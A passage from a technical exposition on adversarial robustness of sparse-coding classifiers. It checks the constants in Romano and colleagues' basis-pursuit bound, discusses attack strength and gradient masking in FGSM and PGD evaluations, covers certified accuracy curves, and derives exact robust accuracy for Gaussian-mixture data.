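For four nonzeros this means μ ≤ 1/11, or about 0.091. The ratio between the largest and smallest coefficients does not matter. The Welch bound does not rule out such a dictionary unless it has more than 571 atoms, so 150 atoms is well within the limit. The formula for the threshold does not contain μ, so it gives the same number even for a dictionary that violates the condition. If an experimenter plots that number without checking the coherence, the theorem may not support the plotted line.

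### Where the constant 7.5 comes from

The central constant in Corollary 2, 7.5, also appears in an earlier theorem in *Working Locally Thinking Globally* (2017), a study of sparse signals built from shifted copies of short atoms. It can be derived from the conditions that hold at the minimum. There, each atom's inner product with the unexplained part of the signal is ξ or −ξ if the estimate uses that atom, and lies between those values otherwise.

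First restrict the minimisation to the k atoms that are really in the signal. Let G be the k × k matrix of their inner products. The conditions at the minimum then give

G(Γ − Γ̂) = ξg − h,

where the entries of g lie between −1 and 1 and h contains the inner products of the k atoms with δ. No entry of h exceeds ε. With ξ = 4ε, every entry on the right-hand side is therefore at most 5ε in absolute value.

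To get from there to the coefficients, let a be the largest absolute entry of Γ − Γ̂. Multiplying by G leaves that entry in place, because the diagonal of G contains ones, and adds at most (k − 1)μa from the others. The corresponding entry on the left-hand side is thus at least a − (k − 1)μa, so

a ≤ 5ε / (1 − (k − 1)μ).

The condition on k keeps (k − 1)μ below ⅓, so inverting the matrix of correlations between atoms multiplies the error by less than 1.5. The largest coefficient error is therefore below 1.5 × 5ε = 7.5ε.

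The remaining step is to show that basis pursuit selects no absent atoms when it can use the whole dictionary. Errors in the k coefficients contribute at most kμa to an absent atom's inner product with the residual, which is at most 2.5ε under the condition on k. The attack contributes at most ε. The total is at most 3.5ε, which is below the penalty of 4ε, so basis pursuit selects no absent atom and the restricted solution also solves the full problem.

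The penalty is larger than it needs to be. *Just Relax* (Tropp, 2006) shows that a penalty of 2ε is enough for the same minimisation when kμ is at most ⅓. Tropp separates the part of the noise that the signal's own atoms can reproduce from the rest, and only the rest can make the minimisation select atoms that are absent from the signal. The coefficient error is then at most about 4.22ε, with at most 3ε from the penalty and √1.5 ε from the noise. For four nonzeros, Tropp's condition requires μ ≤ 1/12, which is only slightly stricter than the 1/11 in Corollary 2.

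### An inconsistency in Corollary 2

The derivation bounds the largest coefficient error, which is an ℓ∞ norm. The Cauchy–Schwarz step needs the ℓ2 norm. If k coefficients each have an error of at most 7.5ε, the ℓ2 error is at most 7.5√k ε, which gives

ε < M / (7.5 √k ‖w‖₂).

In the preprint of their paper, Romano and colleagues instead print 7.5ε as a bound on the ℓ2 error. Then they divide by the full number of nonzeros:

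ε < M / (7.5 k ‖w‖₂).

These two statements are inconsistent. If the ℓ2 bound were right, there would be no reason to divide by k. For the experiment, the candidate values differ by a factor of four.

| How the bound of 7.5ε enters | Threshold for the experiment |
|---|---|
| As an ℓ2 error, with no further factor | 0.133 |
| As the largest coefficient error, multiplied by √k | 0.067 |
| As in the printed final formula, multiplied by k | 0.033 |

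The proven value is 0.067. The theorem in *Working Locally Thinking Globally* bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the coefficient error by 7.5 times the noise level, and Tropp's bounds use the same norm. Romano and colleagues also multiply by √k when they prove the corresponding result for thresholding.

A small example shows that the printed ℓ2 bound is false. With four perpendicular atoms, an unperturbed signal and a penalty of 4ε, basis pursuit shrinks each of the four coefficients by exactly 4ε, as long as 4ε is below the smallest of them. The ℓ2 error is then 4ε × √4 = 8ε, which exceeds the printed bound of 7.5ε. This removes the argument for using 0.133 as a guarantee, though the example does not produce a wrong label at a perturbation size below 0.133, since shrinking the coefficients need not reverse the score.

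The printed final formula is still valid, because 0.033 is below 0.067, but it gives only half the threshold that the proof allows. The gap grows with the number of nonzeros, and with 16 the formula gives a quarter of what the proof allows. The extra factor may come from the paper's multi-layer theorem, in which √k appears twice when there is only one layer. Romano and colleagues later published the paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Imaging and Vision*, and anyone quoting the formula should compare the two versions.

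*Working Locally Thinking Globally* also tested the ℓ∞ bound numerically. The experiment used a dictionary with a coherence of 0.09, random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 and a penalty of four times the noise level. The largest coefficient error stayed below 7.5 times the noise level whenever the number of nonzeros met the theorem's condition, which allows about four nonzeros at that coherence. This is consistent with the bound, though random noise is a much weaker test than noise chosen to cause the largest error.

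Tropp's smaller constant would raise the threshold from 0.067 to about 0.118 without changing the classifier's form. With a penalty of 2ε and a largest coefficient error of 4.22ε, the same conversion gives 1/(4.22 × 2).

### Which classifier has the larger threshold

The theoretical bound for basis pursuit is not always better than the one for thresholding, although Romano and colleagues conclude from the experiment with 40 atoms that it is better. The table gives the largest perturbation size each guarantee can cover, with the best β for thresholding and the value of 0.067 for basis pursuit.

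| Coherence μ | Thresholding | Basis pursuit | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.067 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.067 | 0.46 |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.44 |
| 0.058 | none | 0.067 | 0.39 |
| 0.09 | none | 0.067 | 0.30 |

Thresholding has a larger guarantee than basis pursuit when the coherence is below about 0.026. Using the printed value of 0.033 for basis pursuit raises this crossover to 0.031. With the unsupported value of 0.133, thresholding still has the larger guarantee at any coherence below 0.017, which a dictionary of 40 atoms can easily achieve.

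The ranking in the published plot could still be correct for the dictionary and β that Romano and colleagues used, but they report neither the coherence nor β, so a reader cannot reconstruct the setting. A poor choice of β alone can reverse the ranking. With perpendicular atoms, the thresholding guarantee falls below 0.067 if β is above 0.433 or below 0.067.

When the atoms are perpendicular and β equals ξ, the thresholding and basis-pursuit classifiers give the same label to every input. Tropp notes that when the dictionary is unitary, meaning that its atoms are perpendicular and span the whole space, the penalised minimisation can be solved explicitly by taking the signal's inner products with the atoms and soft-thresholding them at the penalty. The same is true of 40 perpendicular atoms in 100 dimensions, since the part of the signal outside their span does not affect the solution.

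With both parameters set to 4ε, the two methods' noise thresholds differ only because of their proofs. The proof for thresholding bounds each coefficient error by ε + 4ε = 5ε, which gives a noise threshold of 1/(5 × 2) = 0.1. The proof for basis pursuit multiplies the same 5ε by 1.5, to allow for correlations that perpendicular atoms do not have, and gives 0.067. The rest of thresholding's advantage, from 0.1 to 0.25, arises because it can use a β barely larger than ε. Neither difference means that one method is more robust than the other on these signals.

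Basis pursuit has a theoretical guarantee at coherence up to 1/11, compared with 1/28 for thresholding. Unlike the thresholding guarantee, the basis pursuit guarantee does not shrink as the largest coefficient grows. With 150 atoms, only basis pursuit can have a positive threshold, so the paper's ranking holds in that experiment if the dictionary's coherence is below 1/11.

### Choosing β and the penalty before the attack

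In both corollaries, a parameter of the classifier depends on ε. Thresholding requires β above 8μ + ε, and basis pursuit uses a penalty of 4ε. Taken literally, the corollaries require the defender to know ε, the attacker's budget, before choosing the classifier.

If the experimenter resets β or ξ at every perturbation size, each point on the accuracy curve belongs to a different classifier. The usual argument that robust accuracy cannot rise with ε then no longer applies, because a larger penalty might suit the signals better. A plot should therefore indicate whether β and ξ were fixed or varied with ε.

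For the guarantees, the defender can use one fixed setting against every attack below the noise threshold. With a fixed β, thresholding is safe for every ε below the smaller of β − 8μ and 0.5 − 6μ − β. These two bounds are equal at β = 0.25 + μ, where both are 0.25 − 7μ, the best noise threshold found above. Similarly, a fixed penalty of 4/15 (about 0.267) covers basis pursuit for every ε below 0.067.

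Misjudging the size of the attack can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular and the defender sets β to 0.1, expecting perturbations smaller than that. An attack of size 0.2 can then put nonzero coefficients on absent atoms, and Corollary 1 gives no guarantee, although a better β would have covered attacks up to 0.25. Setting β to 0.4 removes absent atoms even under strong attacks, but it shrinks the real coefficients so much that the guarantee again ends at 0.1.

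Fixing the parameters removes the need to know ε, but the model must still be known because the best β depends on the coherence, the number of nonzeros, the largest coefficient, the margin and the length of w. These are unknown for photographs, which is why Sulam and colleagues call the model's assumptions "rather stringent".

They keep the basis-pursuit estimate but fix the penalty, and they replace the assumptions with the encoder gap, which can be measured on each input. Each atom has a value equal to the penalty minus the absolute value of its inner product with the unexplained part of the signal. This value is zero for atoms in use and shows how far each other atom is from entering the estimate. For a chosen number s, the encoder gap is the (s + 1)th smallest of these values. If the penalty is 0.2 and five atoms have absolute inner products of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02, the values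 are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18. The gap is 0.05 for s = 2 and 0.15 for s = 3.

Sulam and colleagues' bound on robust error requires the gap to exceed 2ε on every training signal. In the example, s = 2 allows perturbations up to 0.025 and s = 3 up to 0.075. But the bound also depends on how well D preserves the lengths of vectors with s nonzeros, which gets worse as s increases. Raising the penalty also widens the gap, but it can make the classifier less accurate on the training data.

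## Measuring accuracy under attack and plotting it against the thresholds

A proof of a noise threshold does not describe how a classifier behaves beyond that threshold. To measure this, the experimenter attacks the classifier at a series of perturbation sizes, plots the remaining accuracy against perturbation size, and marks the threshold on the perturbation axis.

### Producing the curve

The experimenter chooses a list of ε values, attacks every test signal at each value and records the share that the classifier still labels correctly. Plotting these shares against ε gives the accuracy curve. Each noise threshold appears as a dashed vertical line.

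The spacing of the ε values matters because the thresholds are small. With perpendicular atoms, the guarantees cover ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.067 for basis pursuit and 0.25 for thresholding, but labels may not change until ε is well above 1. A list of 20 evenly spaced values from 0 to 4 would include only zero below 0.067, so it would hardly test the basis pursuit guarantee. A better list has closely spaced values up to about twice the threshold and wider spacing after that.

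A signal that is misclassified under attack at one value of ε should count as misclassified at every larger value, because the attacker can still use the smaller perturbation. Without this rule, accuracy measured with FGSM can rise as ε grows, since a longer step may carry the signal past the region where the classifier is wrong.

### The two plots of Romano and colleagues

Romano and colleagues drew one plot for each dictionary, showing each classifier's accuracy under FGSM as a solid curve and the thresholds as dashed lines. They state their conclusions from the plots but give no table of values.

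They conclude that, with 40 atoms, basis pursuit has the better theoretical bound, the measured accuracy of both classifiers agrees with the theory, and the bounds are not tight. They attribute the looseness to the worst-case assumptions in the proofs. The two accuracy curves are close together, which they attribute to the dictionary's very low coherence. With 150 atoms, basis pursuit is clearly more accurate under attack.

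A curve agrees with its threshold if accuracy stays at 100% up to the dashed line, since the theory predicts nothing beyond that point. The bound is loose if accuracy falls only well beyond the line. Thresholding with 150 atoms has no positive threshold, so any curve would have agreed with the theory. The theory also doesn't predict the order of the two curves, because a classifier with a smaller guarantee can tolerate more noise.

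Such a plot is also a weak test of a threshold's exact value. If accuracy first falls near ε = 1, the proven value of 0.067 for basis pursuit and the unsupported value of 0.133 both lie on the flat part of the curve, so the plot could not have revealed the inconsistency in Corollary 2.

### Matching the norms

Both corollaries bound the ℓ2 norm of the noise, but FGSM in its usual form changes every entry by the same amount a, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 10a in 100 dimensions. An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.067 therefore covers FGSM steps of up to 0.0067 per entry.

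The experimenter can either plot the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation or derive a guarantee for ℓ∞ noise. For thresholding, deriving the ℓ∞ guarantee requires one change to the proof. The noise enters only through its inner product with an atom, which is at most the ℓ∞ norm of the noise times the ℓ1 norm of the atom. For a randomly oriented atom of length 1 in 100 dimensions, the ℓ1 norm is about 8. With perpendicular atoms, the ℓ∞ threshold is then about 0.25/8 = 0.031, slightly better than the 0.025 obtained by dividing the ℓ2 threshold by 10.

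### Why a sign step is weaker than an ℓ2 step

Even after rescaling, FGSM is not the most damaging ℓ2 attack. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the n entries of the signal. If the score is linear, a step of ℓ2 length ε directly against g lowers it by ε‖g‖₂. A sign step of the same length changes each entry by ε/√n and lowers the score by (ε/√n)‖g‖₁. The ratio of the two reductions is

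‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂).

Suppose the entries of g are independent Gaussian values with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of such an entry is

2 ∫₀^∞ t · exp(−t²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dt = σ√(2/π).

For large n, ‖g‖₁ is therefore close to nσ√(2/π) and ‖g‖₂ is close to σ√n, so the ratio ‖g‖₁/(√n‖g‖₂) is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80. In 100 dimensions, its standard deviation across random gradients is about 0.02.

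The ratio depends on the gradient. If all entries have the same absolute value, the ratio is 1 and the sign step is optimal. If only one entry is nonzero and the code still moves every input entry, the ratio is 1/√n, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions, because FGSM uses nearly all of its ℓ2 budget on entries that do not affect the score.

For a linear classifier, a sign step of ℓ2 size ε lowers accuracy as much as the worst perturbation of size 0.8ε. The accuracy curve under sign steps is therefore the true robust accuracy curve stretched horizontally by 1/0.8 = 1.25.

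The effect is large when most signals have similar margins. For example, with 40 perpendicular, randomly oriented atoms and no soft threshold, the score is w·(Dᵀx) = (Dw)·x. This is a linear classifier whose weight vector Dw has length 1, so an attack can change a signal's predicted label once ε exceeds |w·Γ|. All the selected signals have |w·Γ| of at least 1, and about 75% have |w·Γ| below 1.25 under the Gaussian approximation used earlier for the selected scores. At ε = 1.25, true robust accuracy is therefore about 25%, but accuracy under the rescaled FGSM is still 100%.

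### Which scale the published plots use

Romano and colleagues call the quantity on the horizontal axis the noise level or amplitude and do not state its norm. They describe their image experiments as FGSM with increasing amplitude, and amplitude in FGSM normally means the change per entry. This suggests, but does not establish, that the axis shows the change per entry. If they plotted the attack per entry and the thresholds in ℓ2, the accuracy curves are ten times too far to the left relative to the dashed lines.

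Their conclusions are consistent with either scale. For the linear classifier above, FGSM causes its first errors at an ℓ2 norm of 1.25, or 0.125 per entry. The printed formula for basis pursuit gives a threshold of 0.033. The first errors would appear at about 38 times the threshold on a correct plot, and at about 4 times the threshold on a mismatched plot that uses the per-entry size. The bound looks loose in both cases, but the mismatch makes it look ten times tighter than it is. The mismatch could also make a correct theorem look false, because with a thresholding guarantee of 0.25, the accuracy curve would start to fall at half the guaranteed size.

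Romano and colleagues attacked nonlinear classifiers, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude. Reporting the ℓ2 norm of the perturbations would settle the question.

### Random noise as a control

A third curve, for random noise of the same ℓ2 norm, shows how much of the damage depends on the attacker's choice of direction. To draw it, the experimenter adds to each signal a vector of length ε in a uniformly random direction.

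In 100 dimensions, such noise typically shifts a linear score by a tenth as much as the worst perturbation does, and half the time it moves the score away from the boundary. The following estimates are for the same linear classifier with 40 perpendicular atoms.

| ℓ2 size ε | Worst perturbation | FGSM rescaled to ε | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
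| 1.5 | 5% | 34% | 100% |
| 2.0 | under 1% | 2% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

A typical signal has length 3, so random noise more than three times as long as the signal still leaves most labels unchanged.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this comparison to nonlinear classifiers. They proved that if the decision boundary is smooth and curves little, random noise in d dimensions must be about √d times as long as the worst perturbation to change a label. For a single random direction, the theorem's constants bound this ratio only loosely. In the linear case with 100 dimensions, the median distance to the boundary along a random line through a signal is about 15 times the worst-case distance.

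They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. This perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case perturbation in the full space. For four image networks and subspaces with a hundredth as many dimensions as the input, the measured lengths averaged 1.04 to 1.10 times the prediction. In the sparse-signal experiment, the same test with subspaces of 4 and 25 dimensions should give factors of about 5 and 2. Clearly different factors would suggest that the boundary bends near the signals, which is likely for the thresholding and basis-pursuit classifiers because their scores change slope whenever an atom enters or leaves the estimate.

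The control also checks whether the attack works. If accuracy under FGSM is no lower than under random noise of the same norm, the gradient gives the attack no useful direction, and the FGSM curve should not count as evidence of robustness.

### How a gradient attack misses absent atoms

FGSM uses the gradient at the unperturbed signal. For the thresholding classifier, this gradient is the sum of wᵢdᵢ over the active atoms, those with nonzero coefficients in the estimate. For basis pursuit it is

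D_A (D_Aᵀ D_A)⁻¹ w_A,

where D_A contains the active atoms and w_A their weights. Neither formula contains the weights of absent atoms, although an attacker can change the score by bringing those atoms into the estimate.

For example, suppose a signal contains four of 40 perpendicular atoms, each with a coefficient of 1.5 and a weight of 0.2, so its true score is 1.2. The other 36 atoms have equal weights of about 0.153, so the weight vector w has length 1. Soft thresholding with β = 0.1 reduces the four coefficients to 1.4 and the score to 1.12.

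An ℓ2 step of length ε against the gradient lowers each of the four active coefficients by ε/2 and leaves those of the absent atoms unchanged. The score reaches zero at ε = 2.8, when all four inner products equal the threshold. It stays at zero until ε = 3.2 and changes sign only for longer steps.

If the attacker instead moves against Dw, which involves all 40 atoms, the active inner products fall to about 1.17 at ε = 1.67 and contribute 0.85 to the score. The absent ones become −0.255, or −0.155 after soft thresholding, and together contribute −0.85. The score is then zero, and any longer step in this direction changes the label. No smaller perturbation can change it. The single gradient step therefore overstates the robustness of this signal by a factor of 1.9, and a sign step is an even weaker attack.

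The same problem arises in trained networks. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, report that in a network trained on MNIST, more neurons switch on or off as the perturbation grows. A gradient computed before those switches does not account for them.

The gradient used by FGSM can be exactly zero. Corollary 2 sets the penalty to 4ε, so if an experimenter resets it at every perturbation size, the penalty reaches 2 at ε = 0.5. No coefficient in the experiment exceeds 2, so with perpendicular atoms the estimate for every unperturbed signal is then zero, as are the score and its gradient. The gradient therefore gives FGSM no direction for the perturbation, and the plotted accuracy depends on how the code labels a score of zero.

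Differentiating through an iterative solver can also introduce errors. If the attack runs the solver for a few iterations and the test runs it for many, the attack targets a different classifier from the one being tested. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a similar fault in defences that clean images with a diffusion model, where researchers had computed incorrect gradients through the model's many steps. For basis pursuit, Sulam and colleagues use an iterative solver only to find the active atoms, then calculate the coefficients exactly. An experimenter can compute the gradient for those atoms from the formula above, then check it by moving the signal slightly in several random directions and measuring how the score changes.

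### Checking the strength of the attack

Evaluators now usually run several attacks and keep the worst result for each input. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says that defences are commonly overestimated because of gradients that mislead the attack (gradient masking), poor attack settings and too narrow a range of attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients.

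PGD is the natural first replacement for FGSM. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran it for 20 steps of 0.25ε from three random starting points on small networks trained on images of clothing, and counted an image as robust only if every run failed. For the sparse-signal experiment, each step should follow the gradient rather than its signs, and the projection should return the signal to the ℓ2 ball. Durgule also found that average loss and gradient alignment during the attack looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies, so a smooth attack path is poor evidence of robustness.

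A common check for gradient masking is to increase the number of steps and restarts and see whether accuracy falls further. *MemLoss* (2025) reports only a slight fall and concludes that its model is free of gradient masking. A slight fall alone does not justify that conclusion, although the paper also used AutoAttack. In the example above, a perturbation of 1.67 is enough to change the label, but PGD with ε = 2 can never change it when started at the unperturbed signal, however many steps it takes. Its gradient always involves the same four atoms, and the lowest score it can reach is 0.32.

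Random starting points help because they can activate absent atoms before the first gradient step. In 100 dimensions, a random start of length 2 changes each inner product by about 0.2, so about 60% of the absent atoms exceed the threshold of 0.1 and their weights enter the gradient. One start may not be enough, because some of these atoms have coefficients of the wrong sign, and small steps may push them back to zero and leave them there.

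A transfer attack is a test that takes less computation in this case. The experimenter computes the perturbation for a copy of the classifier that has no soft threshold, so its gradient is Dw, and applies that perturbation to the original classifier. The label changes when the perturbation's size is just above 1.67. Perturbations made for the thresholding classifier are also worth trying on basis pursuit, and vice versa. If basis pursuit then loses much more accuracy than it did under its own FGSM attack, part of the advantage that Romano and colleagues measured with 150 atoms came from a weak attack.

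The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read marks on ballots and found gradients of exactly zero in two of them. These networks were so confident that the gradient was lost to limited numerical precision. In a third network, the effect of a PGD attack did not change steadily with ε, which is another sign of a failing attack. Counting an input misclassified at one ε as misclassified at every larger ε hides this sign, so the experimenter should look at the raw results first. A modified loss overcame the zero gradients. In the two-class sparse experiment, the attack can lower y·f(x) directly, which avoids a loss that flattens at high confidence.

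Small problems allow an exact search for the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero. Once the active atoms and the signs of their coefficients are fixed, the score and the conditions that keep those atoms active are linear in the perturbation, so finding the minimum is a quadratic programme that standard software solves exactly. Eight atoms give at most 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of positive, negative and absent coefficients, but 40 atoms give about 10¹⁹, which is too many to check. The experimenter can instead run PGD on many small problems and compare its results with the exact minima. If the perturbations PGD finds there are 20% larger than the minima, those it finds on the full problem are probably too large as well, though not necessarily by the same amount.

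### From a dashed line to a certified curve

Sulam and colleagues repeated the sparse-signal test with PGD instead of FGSM. The attack changed no label below the dashed line, and they describe the bound as "somewhat loose". Since PGD is the stronger attack, FGSM's weakness is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the earlier experiment. But the two tests used different dictionaries, margins and guarantees, so their gaps are not directly comparable.

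The dashed line also has a different meaning in Sulam and colleagues' plot. They calculate a certified radius for each signal, a perturbation size below which its label cannot change, and draw the line at the smallest radius in the test set. Unlike a noise threshold, the line covers only the signals they tested, and a new signal could have a smaller radius.

Plotting certified accuracy as a curve, instead of drawing a dashed line at the smallest radius, uses every signal's radius. For basis pursuit with four nonzero coefficients and ‖w‖₂ = 1, a signal with margin |w·Γ| has a radius of |w·Γ|/15, provided the penalty is 4ε at each perturbation size ε. With 40 atoms and the Gaussian approximation, certified accuracy is 100% up to a perturbation size of 0.067, 50% at about 0.075 and 10% at about 0.093. The curve is steep because the selected signals have similar margins.

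Certified accuracy also makes the selection unnecessary, because each signal has its own radius. The median radius over all draws is about 0.022, and only 3.8% of draws have a radius of 0.067 or more.

If the classifier's parameters are fixed, a larger margin increases the radius only up to a limit. For thresholding with perpendicular atoms, the radius is the smaller of β and |w·Γ|/2 − β. At β = 0.3, a signal with a score of 1 has a radius of 0.2, and one with a score of 1.2 has a radius of 0.3. Larger scores do not increase the radius, because noise above 0.3 could bring absent atoms into the estimate. Certified accuracy therefore drops from about 34% to zero at ε = 0.3. At β = 0.25, every selected signal has a radius of 0.25, so the curve has a single vertical drop at ε = 0.25.

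The certificate of Sulam and colleagues has a similar cap. For a weight vector of length 1, their certified radius is the largest value, over all choices of s, of

min{τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − μ₍ₛ₋₁₎)}.

Here τₛ is the encoder gap, ρ is the signal's margin and μ₍ₛ₋₁₎ measures the total correlation between one atom and any s − 1 others, which is at most (s − 1)μ, where μ is the coherence. The earlier example had a penalty of 0.2 and encoder gaps of 0.05 for s = 2 and 0.15 for s = 3. If μ is 0.054 and the margin is 0.05, s = 2 gives 0.025 and s = 3 gives 0.047, so the radius is at least 0.047 and is limited by the margin. If the margin is 0.2, s = 3 gives 0.075, limited by the encoder gap. Since the gap cannot exceed the penalty, no signal can have a radius above half the penalty, here 0.1, whatever its margin.

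### Reporting slack as a ratio

An attack may not find the smallest perturbation that changes a signal's label, so dividing the size it finds by the certified radius gives only an upper bound on the slack. To measure this bound, the experimenter finds, for each signal, the smallest ε at which any of the attacks succeeds. Bisection between a failed and a successful ε works well if success at one ε implies success at every larger ε.

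For the example signal with β = 0.1, the guarantee for thresholding allows a perturbation of 0.1.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 size needed | Ratio to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.67 | 17 |
| Transfer from the classifier without a soft threshold | 1.67 | 17 |
| One step along the classifier's own gradient | 3.2 | 32 |

The weak attack accounts for nearly half of the ratio of 32, so reporting the whole ratio as the looseness of the theorem would be wrong.

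The median of these ratios describes a typical signal, and the minimum tests the guarantee, since a ratio below 1 would mean there is an error. The experimenter should report how many signals withstand every attack at every tested size, because omitting them would bias the median downwards. Signals without a positive guarantee have no finite ratio and also need a separate count.

Dividing the ε at which accuracy falls below 50% by the noise threshold compares a typical signal with the worst signal in the model, so the ratio can be large even when the guarantee for each signal is nearly exact. For instance, suppose half the signals change label at 1 and half at 10, and the guarantee is exact for each. The noise threshold is then 1, but accuracy falls below 50% only at 10, so the ratio is 10 even though the true slack of every signal is 1.

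## Gaussian data, where robust accuracy can be calculated exactly

When the inputs come from two Gaussian classes and the classifier is linear, a short formula gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size. An experimenter can then compare the guaranteed accuracy, or the accuracy measured under attack, with the true value, which was missing from the sparse-signal plots.

### The formula

The Gaussian mixture model draws a label y, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and then an input

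x = yθ + σz.

Here θ is the class mean (μ already stands for coherence), σ is the noise level and z has n independent standard Gaussian entries. The inputs form two round clouds centred at θ and −θ.

A linear classifier with score w·x has the margin y(w·x) = w·θ + σy(w·z). The last term is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The worst perturbation of size ε lowers every margin by ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w, so an input survives if its margin is larger than that. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t. Then

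R(ε) = Φ( (w·θ − ε‖w‖\*) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) states this result for every ℓp norm. It also allows noise with any covariance matrix Σ, for which √(wᵀΣw) replaces σ‖w‖₂.

For ℓ2 attacks and w = θ, the formula reduces to Φ((‖θ‖₂ − ε)/σ). With a mean of length 2 and σ = 1, it gives the following values.

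| ℓ2 size ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 15.9% |

At ε = 2 the attacker can move the centre of each cloud onto the decision boundary, so half of the inputs end up on the wrong side. The number of dimensions does not affect this curve.

For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, so robust accuracy depends on how the mean θ is distributed across its entries as well as on its length. If there are 100 dimensions and every entry of θ is 0.2, the length is again 2 and robust accuracy is Φ(2 − 10ε), or 84.1% at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. If one entry is 2 and the others are zero, robust accuracy is Φ(2 − ε), or 97.1% at the same size. The two problems have the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of any given size.

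### Why no threshold covers every input

For Gaussian data, the only valid noise threshold is zero, because some correctly classified inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. In the example, an input's signed distance from the boundary (negative if the input is misclassified) is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so its density is positive at zero. Correctly classified inputs within 0.1 of the boundary make up about 0.6% of all inputs, and those within 0.01 make up about 0.05%. Another 2.3% of inputs are misclassified before any attack.

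A guarantee that covers most inputs can be much larger.

| Share of inputs to cover | Largest ℓ2 size ε |
|---|---|
| All | none |
| 99% | none |
| 97% | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.72 |
| 75% | 1.33 |

Every value in the table is exact, so the choice between "all inputs" and "most inputs" can make a bound vacuous even if every step in its proof is tight.

Using the smallest tolerance in a test set does not solve the problem. In a test set of N inputs, the smallest tolerance among those correctly classified averages about 1/(0.054N), where 0.054 is the density of the distances at zero. That is 0.019 for 1,000 inputs and 0.0019 for 10,000. A dashed line at this value would move towards zero as the test set grew, although the robust accuracy curve would stay the same.

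The sparse-signal experiments avoided this by discarding signals near the boundary. That would not be enough here, because the labels come from y, not from the score. If the experimenter discarded every input within distance 1 of the boundary, about 0.16% of the remaining inputs would still be on the wrong side.

### The best robust classifier

When the Gaussian classes are isotropic, an ℓ2 attack subtracts ε/σ from the argument of Φ, whatever the direction of w. The direction w = θ therefore gives both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy.

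No nonlinear classifier can have higher robust accuracy. If the attacker moves every input by ε towards the mean of the other class, the result is two Gaussian classes whose means have length ‖θ‖₂ − ε. No classifier can label those with accuracy above Φ((‖θ‖₂ − ε)/σ), and the linear classifier reaches that value. In the example, its exact robust accuracy of 84.1% at ε = 1 is therefore the highest that any classifier can achieve.

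If one class is more common, the best robust classifier is still linear but its cut-off depends on ε. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove this using the fact that half-spaces grow least, in Gaussian probability, when expanded by ε. For σ = 1 and a share π of inputs in class 1, the best classifier predicts class 1 when

θ·x > ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(1 − ε/‖θ‖₂)).

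They plot a case with a mean of length 1, a 20% share for class 1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.5. Their formulas give these error rates:

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off without attack (0.69) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best cut-off for ε = 0.5 (1.39) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predict the larger class | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the classifier with the best clean accuracy is less accurate than one that ignores the input. More training data would not change this, because both cut-offs are already calculated from the true distribution.

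Dobriban and colleagues also give an example with three Gaussian classes on a line, the middle one slightly rarer than the other two. Without an attack, the best classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. Under attack, a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower error. Choosing the most probable class at each input may therefore not minimise error under attack, because the decision at one point also affects robustness at nearby points.

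Unequal noise creates a conflict even when the classes are equally common. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a self-contained proof of a result already known in equivalent forms. For ℓ2 attacks smaller than ‖θ‖₂, the best weight vector is

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹θ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is the number for which τ‖w‖₂ = ε. Without an attack, τ is zero and the classifier gives most weight to features with little noise. As ε grows, τ rises and the noise levels matter less.

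Suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. At ε = 0.5, τ is about 0.26.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack: (2, 30) | 99.98% | 28.6% |
| Best for ε = 0.5: (1.59, 1.13) | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The second feature is precise, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift it by more than its mean. A classifier that relies on it is almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs but less accurate than random guessing under attack.

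### Predicting the accuracy of trained classifiers

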